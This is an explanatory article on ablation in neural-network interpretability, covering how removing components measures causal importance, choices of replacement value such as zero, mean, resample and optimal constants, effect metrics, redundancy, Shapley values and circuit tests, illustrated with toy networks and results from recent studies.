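# Causal importance of model components: what ablation measures and how learned predictors approximate it

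## How removing a component tests whether a network depends on it

Ablation means removing one part of a trained neural network during a computation to test whether the network's output depends on that part. The word comes from physiology, where experimenters destroyed a small piece of an animal's brain tissue and recorded what the animal could no longer do. In AI research, ablation is used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of that field, describes ablation as a test of causal necessity, in which researchers remove a part and measure how far performance drops.

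A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, that are set during training. A forward pass is one run of the function on one input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove or alter separately. To ablate a component, the researcher replaces its contribution with an uninformative value, or scales it down, and runs the rest of the forward pass as usual, without retraining the network. Zero is the simplest replacement value, but other choices can change the result. Because the network isn't retrained, ablation tests whether the existing network depends on the component. It doesn't show whether a network that had never had the component would have managed without it. Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for a different experiment, in which researchers retrain a system without one of its design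 features.

### What there is to remove

Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. In between, each position in the text carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

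$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial token vector, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the attention block and multilayer perceptron of layer $k$ add. The formula is slightly idealised because it leaves out the steps that rescale the stream between layers.

Both terms can be split further. An attention block is a sum of attention heads. Each head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the positions it can attend to, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. This moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. One weight matrix multiplies the stream, a nonlinear function acts on each resulting number, and a second weight matrix maps the results back to the stream.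 Each intermediate number is a neuron, and it contributes its value times one column of the second matrix. Layers, heads and neurons are therefore all terms in sums, so a researcher can delete one and keep the others. Any weight matrix is also a sum of rank-one matrices (outer products of two vectors), and these subcomponents can be removed individually too.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It has 24 heads and 12,288 neurons, divided equally among four layers. The team split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up doing anything.

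### Active is not the same as needed

Early studies of transformers mostly observed these parts without removing any. Attention weights show which words a head draws on, so researchers took heavy attention as a sign of importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how that assumption broke down around 2019. Some researchers found that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions, and others found that removing some heads with high average attention barely hurt a model's performance. Researchers then turned to ablating heads to test their importance.

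Probes raise the same problem. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass). A good probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which they instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They first broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ablating 16 features that the probe weighted heavily and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped it on 6%,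 and ablating 16 random features flipped it on 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features that only the probe weights heavily therefore matter more than the first comparison suggests, though still less than their weight in the probe would lead one to expect.

How often and how strongly a component activates is not a reliable guide to how much the network depends on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine features selected for their link to a task that the model had to learn from its prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating sets of nine other features, matched for frequency and strength of activation, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that activity and importance can differ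 partly because later parts of the network can suppress a subcomponent's effect before the output, even when it responds strongly to the activations that reach it. They record activity and importance separately.

### Measuring the effect

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the ablation effect as a difference between two versions of the network. In simplified notation:

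$$\text{effect}(c) = P(M_{-c}) - P(M)$$

$M$ is the intact network, $M_{-c}$ is the network with component $c$ ablated, and $P$ is whatever number the researcher uses to score the output. If $P$ is the output itself, a negative effect means that the component had been pushing the output up. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same sign can mean different things in different papers. The other components keep their weights and connections, but those downstream of $c$ recompute their values from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes their response to the change.

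A language model outputs many numbers at each position (50,277 in the small model above), and the researcher has to reduce them to one. In the standard test prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the sensible next word is "John". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the intact model gives John a probability of 0.8, Mary 0.1, and all other words a combined 0.1. Ablating one head lowers John to 0.5 and raises Mary to 0.4, while the other words don't change.

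The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It falls from 2.08 to 0.22, an effect of −1.86. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "John", it rises from 0.22 to 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), an effect of +0.47. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two probability distributions as wholes:

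$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0.24 nats when $p$ is the intact model's distribution and $q$ is the ablated model's. Accuracy is unchanged because "John" is still the top answer.

These measures can disagree about whether an ablation made the model worse, as well as by how much. If the text had continued with "Mary", the ablation would lower cross-entropy from 2.30 to 0.92, making the ablated model look better than the intact one. The KL divergence would still be 0.24, because it does not depend on the true continuation. Li and Janson score the ablated network against the intact network's own predictions, and mention the true labels as a common alternative. Their choice seems the right default if the aim is to learn what the network relies on, since its mistakes depend on its components too. However, KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot distinguish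 a component that supports an answer from one that opposes it. The logit difference keeps the sign but covers only two tokens, and would not change if an ablation reduced the probability of both names by the same proportion.

Removing a component often has a small effect, so the choice of measure and threshold matters. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing one name-related feature from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, lowered the mean logit difference from 3.71 to 3.60 and the share of correct answers from 100% to 98.4%. The feature contributes to the model's performance, but calling it "necessary" would overstate its importance.

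### One input or the average

An ablation effect depends on both the component and the input, and ignoring the input causes much confusion. Barez and colleagues write $s(S,x)$ for the effect of ablating components $S$ on input $x$, and $s(S,B)$ for the mean effect over a set of inputs $B$ that exercise some behaviour.

The average effect of removing a component can hide large effects on individual inputs. For example, removing one head might raise cross-entropy by 5 nats on 1% of inputs and leave it unchanged on the rest. A 5-nat increase cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 150, so the head is vital on those inputs, but its average effect is only 0.05 nats. A second head whose removal raises cross-entropy by 0.05 nats on every input has the same average effect. Anyone who ranks heads by their average effects will treat the two as equal and may discard both as negligible.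 Effects can also cancel in the average, as when a component raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it by the same amount on the other half.

Barez and colleagues propose a partial remedy called coverage, the share of inputs on which the absolute value of the effect exceeds some threshold $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.1 nats, the first head scores 1% and the second 0%, so coverage distinguishes them. But 1% still looks small unless the size of the effect is reported with it, and they concede that such thresholds may lack any theoretical basis.

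Most components may well matter only rarely. Bushnaq and colleagues find that, at an average position in the text, 205 of their 9,972 live subcomponents have any importance, so on average each one matters at about one position in fifty. This figure is only an indication, because it comes from a trained network's predictions rather than measured removals, and training also pushed that network to call few subcomponents important. If it is roughly right, a dataset average does little to explain why a model gave a particular answer, even if it works well for shrinking the model.

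### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has six components. On one fixed input its output is

$$\text{output} = 3A - 3B + 2C + \min(1,\, D + E) + 0F$$

Each letter is a mask, a multiplier that is 1 when the component is in place and 0 when it is removed. The term $\min(1, D+E)$ is 1 if D, E or both are in place, and 0 if both are removed. With every component in place, the output is 3 − 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The coefficients could be quite different on another input.

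| Component removed | Output | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | |
| A | 0 | −3 |
| B | 6 | +3 |
| C | 1 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0 |

Ablation effects are not shares of a total. Removing A takes the output to 0, but A is not the only source of that output. C also produces two units, and B takes three away. The six effects sum to −2, although the intact output is 3, because D and E supply one unit between them and removing either one alone does not reveal it.

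Removing B, unlike removing A or C, doubles the output. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance lost under ablation. With the output as the measure of performance, A scores 1, C scores two thirds and B scores −1. Trained networks also contain parts like B. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave four language models true and false versions of the same factual statements and measured the margin, in logits, by which each model favoured the correct verdict. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one neuron consistently pushed towards the wrong verdict. Swapping its value for the one it takes on the opposite statement raised the margin, summed over the true and false versions, by 5.7, compared with the intact model's margin of 18.8. Because they swapped values instead of deleting them, the result matches B's row closely but not exactly.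 An improved output after either intervention does not mean that the network does not use the part.

The three zeros have two different causes. F has a coefficient of 0, so it adds nothing on this input. D and E supply the same unit, so removing either one alone has no effect. Removing one component at a time cannot distinguish these cases. A similar problem arises in practice. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit with a clear function changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because removing the matching direction from the layer's whole output harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids single-feature ablation because it too often shows no effect when other features carry the same information.

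A nonzero effect is fairly solid evidence that the output depended on the removed component for this input, with this replacement value and every other component in place. A zero effect shows much less. It remains an open question what removing a component shows about it when the replacement value and the rest of the network can also vary.

Ablating the 9,972 live subcomponents of that small model one at a time takes 9,972 forward passes for a single text, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every component added. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it intractable to measure directly how far each subcomponent can be ablated, and train small networks to predict it. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such predictions. It compares ablation with learned gates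 (multipliers inside the network) in a model of brain recordings. Two gate designs agreed moderately well on which of seven input features mattered, but their rankings ran counter to the one from ablation, and the feature whose removal did the most damage got the least gate weight. Reading importance off a gate is cruder than training a predictor against ablations, so this result isn't direct evidence against trained predictors. It does show that a learned importance score can be stable and plausible but wrong, and that only actual removals will reveal the error.

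## What replaces the removed component

Suppose that A, in the six-component network above, contributes 3 on every input. Replacing A with zero then has a measured effect of −3, while replacing it with its average contribution, which is also 3, has none. Both measurements are correct, because the network needs A's contribution of 3, but that contribution carries no information about the input and a constant could supply it.

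### Common replacement values

Different replacements can give very different results, as a small example shows. A component takes the values 9, 10 and 14 on three equally common inputs. The correct output equals the component's value, and the loss is the absolute error, so the intact network has a loss of 0.

| Replacement | Value put in | Loss at 9 | Loss at 10 | Loss at 14 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
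| Zero | 0 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | true value plus noise | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Resample | 9, 10 or 14 at random | 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 2.22 |
| Mean | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.67 |

Zero ablation shows what the network would do if the component contributed nothing, which is a sensible test for a component that often contributes nothing. This component's output never comes near zero, and the average loss under zero ablation is more than five times that under mean ablation.

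Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a reference set of inputs. It shows whether the network depends on how the component varies across inputs, so it gives 0 for a component that never varies. The average can be a value that the component never takes, like 11 here.

Resample ablation replaces the component's value with the one it takes on another input, drawn at random. The value is always one the component actually produces, but it usually doesn't fit the current input. In the counterfactual version, the researcher chooses the other input. For the prompt about Mary and John, it might be the same sentence with two different names. This tests more narrowly whether the component carries the names. This kind of activation patching needs pairs of prompts that line up word for word, and Li and Janson point out that many interesting pairs don't. Adding "not" to "Paris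 is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most of the replacement values come from the wrong word.

Gaussian noising adds random noise to the component's value and tests how robust the network is to it. The table uses noise with three times the standard deviation of the component's values, the level Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to obscure the subject of a sentence. In the table, noise does more damage than any replacement except zero, but it removes less information, because 14 plus noise is still higher on average than 9 plus noise. Li and Janson therefore call noising a partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as with zero, the mean or a random resample. Counterfactual replacement is also partial, because the researcher builds the second prompt from the first.

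Information can also leak into a replacement by accident. The prompts in the Mary-and-John task vary in length, so only the longest one reaches the last position, and the "average" at that position is just that prompt's value. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions before averaging. They also don't replace the marker at the start of the text. Its value is the same for every input, so it has no information to remove, but attention heads may rely on it when they attend to little else in the text.

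### Lost information and misleading values

A replacement can do damage by removing the information the component carried about the input, which Li and Janson call deletion. It can also do damage by feeding false information to the rest of the network, which they call spoofing.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and that relies on one component to distinguish them. If the component's information disappeared and the classifier handled the loss sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original answer would be 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The component's information about the true input is gone in both cases, so the extra damage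 comes entirely from the false value. Spoofing can also give the later layers contradictory information that they were not trained to handle, because the replacement points to one input while the remaining components point to another.

Researchers often say that replacements should stay "in distribution", meaning that the network should only receive values like those it met in training. That standard is too strict for internal components. A neuron's neighbours in the same layer usually almost determine its value, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson argue that an unusual combination does no harm if the later layers treat it just like the original. The standard is also too lax, because a normal value can mislead. In the table, 14 is an ordinary value, but using it on an input where the component should be 9 produces the largest error that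 resampling can cause.

Another approach is to switch off random components during training (a method called dropout), so that the network learns to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation would then measure deletion fairly well. However, the researcher would be studying a different network, whose training favored spreading each job over many components so that the network could still work without any one of them.

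### The constant that does least harm

Since every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input, Li and Janson propose choosing the one that hurts the network least. The idea is to measure the best performance that the model could have achieved without the component. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, L\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

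$M$ is again the intact network, $M(X,a)$ is its output on input $X$ when the component has the value $a$, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over the chosen set of inputs. In the example, the constant is 10, the median, because the median minimizes average absolute error. If the loss were squared error, the best constant would be 11, the mean. Mean ablation is therefore the special case of optimal ablation where the loss is squared error and the network's output depends linearly on the component. Language models meet neither condition, so their best constant can be far from the mean.

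No other total ablation does less damage than replacing the component with the constant $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the component, so that $g(a^*)$ is by definition the minimum of $g$. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Resampling draws a random value $A$ independently of the input, so its expected loss is the average of $g(A)$ over the draws, which can't be lower than the minimum. In the example, $g(9)=2$, $g(10)=1.67$ and $g(14)=3$, which average to 2.22. The proof requires independence because a replacement that depended on the input could equal the true value and do no damage, so the guarantee does not cover noising or counterfactual replacement.

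The guarantee also applies only to the average. When the true value is 14, the optimal constant gives an error of 4 and the mean gives an error of 3. When the true value is 10, the optimal constant gives no error, even though the output depends entirely on the component, because the constant equals the true value. If the set of inputs contained only one input, the optimal constant would be the component's actual value and every component would look useless. Optimal ablation can therefore rank components over a whole task, but it can't show whether the output depends on a component for a particular input.

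Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters for all 144 attention heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2-small on the Mary-and-John task. They searched for each component's optimal constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 33% of the effect under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. Like the other replacements, the optimal constant carries no information about the input, so any effect beyond the optimal one is what they call spoofing, which is harm from the replacement value itself. If their constants are close to optimal, spoofing accounted for most of the effect that the older methods measured on this task.

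The ranking of components also changed. The authors treat counterfactual replacement as the best of the older methods because swapping only the names keeps the rest of the prompt consistent. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This suggests that zero ablation is a poor default for whole heads and layers. It is weaker evidence that the optimal ranking is correct, because counterfactual replacement is a partial ablation and there is no special reason to treat its ranking as the true one.

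The choice of replacement can even change whether a circuit looks good or poor. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components or connections meant to account for some behaviour, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for the Mary-and-John task by hand, and Li and Janson searched automatically for better ones. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, they found circuits with fewer connections whose loss was 84–85% lower than that of the hand-built circuit, which makes the human analysis look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-built one by only 29%. Either the earlier researchers had understood the mechanism fairly well and the usual replacements obscured this, or the fitted constants make any reasonable circuit look better than it is.

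Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored internal activations to see which ones brought back "Paris". Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2-XL and compared adding noise with replacing the subject by an optimal constant. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. They had trained the constant to do as little damage as possible, so its figure was probably lower because the noisy words still conveyed some information about the subject.

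Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. Around the middle layers, it recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore gives a sharper picture of which layers matter, but there is no independent record of where the model retrieves the fact to check that picture against. The authors say it remains open whether finding such locations helps with editing facts.

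### What the optimal constant can hide

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it. If a component always sends a strong, exact signal about the input, every possible constant may also signal something specific about the input, leaving no neutral value to use as a replacement.

The opposite risk is that a constant optimized to minimize the damage switches on a mechanism that the intact network doesn't use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, arguing that spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. That seems too optimistic, because language models do contain overlapping parts, as the previous section showed. Makelov and colleagues have also found that patching part of an activation can change a model's behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant. The optimal effect is best read as the least damage that removing the component's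 information must do. A low value shows that the network can work nearly as well with a constant in the component's place, but the intact network may still use the component.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each component needs its own optimization, and for circuits the best constants depend on which components the researcher removes. Search procedures that test thousands of candidate circuits one after another can't refit the constants for each one, so the authors had to fit the constants and the circuit together.

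### When the comparison matters more than the value

The replacement value doesn't always determine the result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

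Removing a tenth of a model is likely to lower its accuracy whatever the removed parts do, so the drop means little on its own. The authors therefore compared the circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in size and mix of types, and with the circuits of the other five tasks.

When the components were heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy more than removing the random set did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But these circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points, because the circuits contain parts that the model needs for nearly everything. When the components were individual neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 points, so those circuits were much more specific.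 They were also much less consistent, since the shared circuit covered only 3.9% of a typical example's own list, compared with 88.6% for heads and perceptrons. These figures come from one of two methods for estimating importance. The other method found circuits that mattered less (11% of original accuracy above the random set for heads and perceptrons), but it showed the same contrast between large and small components.

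Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using averages over prompts that they had altered to change the answer, and reached the same overall conclusion. The accuracy drops for heads and perceptrons correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation, and the average difference between a task's own circuit and the others rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. The neuron results changed more, with the difference growing from 19.9 to 32.2 points in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B.

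The random control is weak in Gemma 2 2B, where the addition circuit includes about 24 of the model's 26 multilayer perceptrons. Only about two remain outside it, so no random set from outside can have the same mix of types. Two circuits of this size must also share at least 22 perceptrons, which makes it nearly impossible for them to be specific. But the finding doesn't depend on Gemma, because the difference was just as small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits mix perceptrons with heads.

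Comparing removals of different sizes can mislead within a single task too. In further tests on Gemma 2 2B, the team used sparse autoencoder features as components. Removing 256 features common to at least half of the Mary-and-John examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The team infers that the common features encode the sentence template and that the features that identify the name differ between examples. This may be true, but each example's own list held at least 1,000 features, and removing roughly four times as many features would probably do more damage whichever ones were chosen.

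### Damage from a disturbance of the same size

Random sets of components control for how much of the network a researcher removes, but not for how far each replacement pushes the network's internal state or how sensitive the network is at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for both in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image as a sequence.

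Suppose a block outputs the vector $x$ and its mean output is $\bar{x}$. Mean ablation changes the residual stream by $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. In the control, the researchers leave $x$ in place and add a copy of $\Delta$ with its entries in random order. This copy has the same length as $\Delta$ and enters at the same point, but its direction is unrelated to what the block computed. If mean ablation hurts performance more than the control does, the block's content matters beyond the size and location of the change.

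In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points over all 50,000 images of a standard test set, and scrambled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Real ablation did significantly more damage than scrambling at only one of the twelve blocks. The damage seemed to depend on where the disturbance occurred. Scrambled changes of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. The ablation scores would therefore mostly measure how fragile the network is at each depth, rather than what each block contributes.

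The control can detect content when it is present. Kousar and Zia ran it on DeiT-Small, a classifier built only from attention layers and perceptrons, and found significant differences in seven of its twelve layers. Real ablation reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled change did. In the first layer, however, real ablation reduced performance by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the scrambled change. That layer's output can therefore be replaced with its average with little loss in performance, even though the network is very sensitive to noise there.

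Ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage, which leaves little room for a large difference. As a share of the damage, the content effect was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T (another attention-based classifier) and 0.91 for DeiT-Small, so MambaVision is less unusual than the first comparison suggests. More fundamentally, equal damage doesn't prove an equal cause, because the scrambled change leaves the block's information in place and adds noise to it, while the real ablation removes the information.

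Blocks that seem replaceable individually can still matter as a group. Removing all six attention blocks caused a 20.6-point drop, compared with 7.8 points for scrambled changes of matching size and alignment.

In this study, resampling hurt performance significantly more than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. Somewhat greater harm is expected because a resampled value differs from the true one by the gap between two random draws, which is typically about √2 times the distance from a draw to the mean. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Using too few scrambles was a larger risk. In Swin-T's first block, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single scramble but 0.32 when averaged over ten.

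### Does removing weights avoid the choice?

Removing a rank-one subcomponent of the weights still involves choosing a replacement value, as a line of algebra shows. The choice is easy to miss because a weight seems to be either in the model or not.

Bushnaq and colleagues write each subcomponent of a weight matrix as $U_c V_c^\top$, where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are its two vectors. When the vector $x$ arrives at one position in the text and each subcomponent has a mask $m_c$, the matrix produces

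$$\sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top x = \sum_c \big(m_c \, V_c^\top x\big)\, U_c$$

The product $V_c^\top x$ is a single number, the subcomponent's inner activation, which sets how much of the fixed vector $U_c$ the subcomponent adds to the output. Multiplying the subcomponent's weights by $m_c$ gives the same result as multiplying its inner activation by $m_c$. Masking a subcomponent at one position therefore scales its inner activation towards zero, and a mask of 0 is zero ablation. If the masks differ between positions, the operation isn't an ordinary edit to the model's weights, because the model uses the same stored matrix at every position.

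Suppose the inner activation takes the values 9, 10 and 14 from the earlier example. A mask of 0 gives an average loss of 11, as before. A mask of 0.5 turns the values into 4.5, 5 and 7, for an average loss of 5.5. The three values are still distinct, so the mask of 0.5 has removed no information. All of the loss comes from moving the values to a scale that the rest of the network isn't fitted to.

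The network's behaviour also doesn't establish zero as the right baseline. We could rewrite the network so that the input to this matrix is shifted and the inner activation becomes −1, 0 or 4, while a bias (a constant that the layer always adds) contributes the missing 10. The rewritten network has the same subcomponent and gives the same output on all three inputs, but removing the subcomponent now leaves an output of 10, and the average loss is 1.67 instead of 11. The measured importance therefore depends on whether the constant part of the signal passes through the subcomponent or through the bias.

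Zero ablation is well justified in one common case. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a network can leave some of its weights unused on an input when the activations have no component in the directions those weights read. The inner activation is then already zero, so removing the subcomponent changes nothing, and any other constant would introduce an error. Suppose a subcomponent's inner activation is 0 on three inputs out of four and 14 on the last. Zero is then the optimal constant under absolute error, with an average error of 3.5, compared with 5.25 for both mean ablation and resampling.

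Zero is therefore a good baseline for subcomponents that output zero on most inputs, but a poor one for those whose output stays near some other value. Parameter decomposition can favour the first kind, because it trains the subcomponents so that as few as possible matter on any one input. The choice of zero therefore affects both which subcomponents the training finds and how important they look afterwards. A subcomponent that supplied the same 10 units on every input would count as important on every input, as A does under zero ablation, even if a single bias could replace it.

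## Redundancy, cancellation and self-repair

In the six-component network, D and E look useless when removed one at a time, but removing both lowers the output from 3 to 2. Removing both A and B changes nothing because their contributions cancel, although each looks important when removed alone.

### Necessity and sufficiency of sets

A set of one or more components is necessary on an input if ablating the whole set materially changes the output. It is sufficient if ablating everything outside the set leaves the output materially unchanged.

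| Left in place | Removed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | none | 3 |
| A, B, C, F | D, E | 2 |
| C, D, E, F | A, B | 3 |
| C, D | A, B, E, F | 3 |
| A, C, D | B, E, F | 6 |
| A | B, C, D, E, F | 3 |

Testing components one at a time doesn't show whether a set of them is necessary or sufficient. D and E are jointly necessary although neither is necessary alone, while A and B are each necessary alone but not jointly. C and D are sufficient without A, even though removing A from the intact network takes the output to 0. In ordinary logic this would be a contradiction, because a sufficient set must include every necessary component. But ablation tests a weaker kind of necessity, which holds only while all the other components are in place. A is needed to offset B, so it is no longer necessary once B is removed.

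Sufficiency can mislead too. Adding A to C and D raises the output to 6, so a sufficient set can stop being sufficient when it grows. A alone also gives 3, but only by coincidence. Of the 64 combinations, 14 reproduce the output, but a matching output doesn't show that a set works the same way as the intact network. The formal definition in the next section guards against such coincidences by requiring many combinations to work at once.

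Redundancy is harder to detect than cancellation. The separate effects of A and B, −3 and +3, add up to 0, which is also the effect of removing both. The separate effects of D and E also add up to 0, but removing both has an effect of −1. This difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction, and it can be detected only by removing both components together. The sum is correct for A and B only because this network adds their terms together, which a researcher couldn't assume about a trained network.

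### Shapley values

Shapley values give a different answer to the question of how much each component matters. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to a network, the method removes the components one after another until none is left, records how much the output falls at each step, and averages over every possible order of removal:

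$$\phi_c = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(R_\pi \cup \{c\}) - v(R_\pi) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $\pi$ ranges over the orders in which they can be removed, $R_\pi$ is the set of components still in place just after $c$ is removed, and $v$ is the output when only the given set is in place.

Six components can be removed in 720 orders. Removing D has no effect in the half of those orders where E is still present, and lowers the output by 1 in the other half, so D's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. E's value is also 0.5, and the values for A, B, C and F are 3, −3, 2 and 0. The six values sum to 3, the difference between the intact output and the output with all six components removed. They are therefore shares of a total, unlike single-removal effects, and they distinguish D and E from F.

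However, removing D never causes a loss of 0.5. The loss is 0 if E is present and 1 if E is absent. The Shapley value of each copy also shrinks as the number of copies grows, so each of ten interchangeable copies of a vital part gets 0.1. Shapley values can also be the same for redundancy and dependence. If the network supplied the unit only when D and E were both present, removing either one would cause a loss of 1 instead of 0, but each would still have a Shapley value of 0.5.

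Shapley values also take a lot of compute. In a model with thousands of components, removing components one at a time in a single order takes thousands of forward passes, and most of those passes run a network that has already lost many of its parts. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit, but they don't identify which components a researcher can remove.

### Joint removals in trained models

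In *From Correlation to Cause*, removing one name-related feature from GPT-2 barely affected performance. Removing fifteen such features at once lowered the mean logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly, the same share as after removing one. The study concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways for the task.

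Removing the study's ten most selective features together is a weak test of redundancy, because each feature affects almost only the prompts whose answer is its own name. Removing one lowers the logit difference on those prompts by an average of 0.67 and hardly changes it on the others. The ten features belong to ten different names out of the sixteen in the study. If the names are equally common, the separate effects should add up to an average fall of 10 × 0.67 ÷ 16, or 0.42, across all prompts. The measured fall was 0.39, so the experiment was close to ten single removals on ten different groups of prompts.

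Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a fall of 0.67 logits rarely reverses a lead of nearly 4. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance in the activation they come from, compared with 99.7% for the full set of 1,024, so features that nobody removed may also carry the name. A stronger test would remove several features that carry the same name on the same prompt.

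In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found a clearer interaction among GPT-2-small's attention heads. They used the hand-built circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. For each prompt, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a matching prompt that mentions three different names, so that no name repeats. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all 144 had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

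The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed, so they then push the output towards the wrong name. No score measured in the intact model would have shown this change of sign.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for any joint removal. If $Y(\mathcal{C})$ is the output after removing the set $\mathcal{C}$, then

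$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \big[ Y(\emptyset) - Y(M) \big] + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(\mathcal{T})$$

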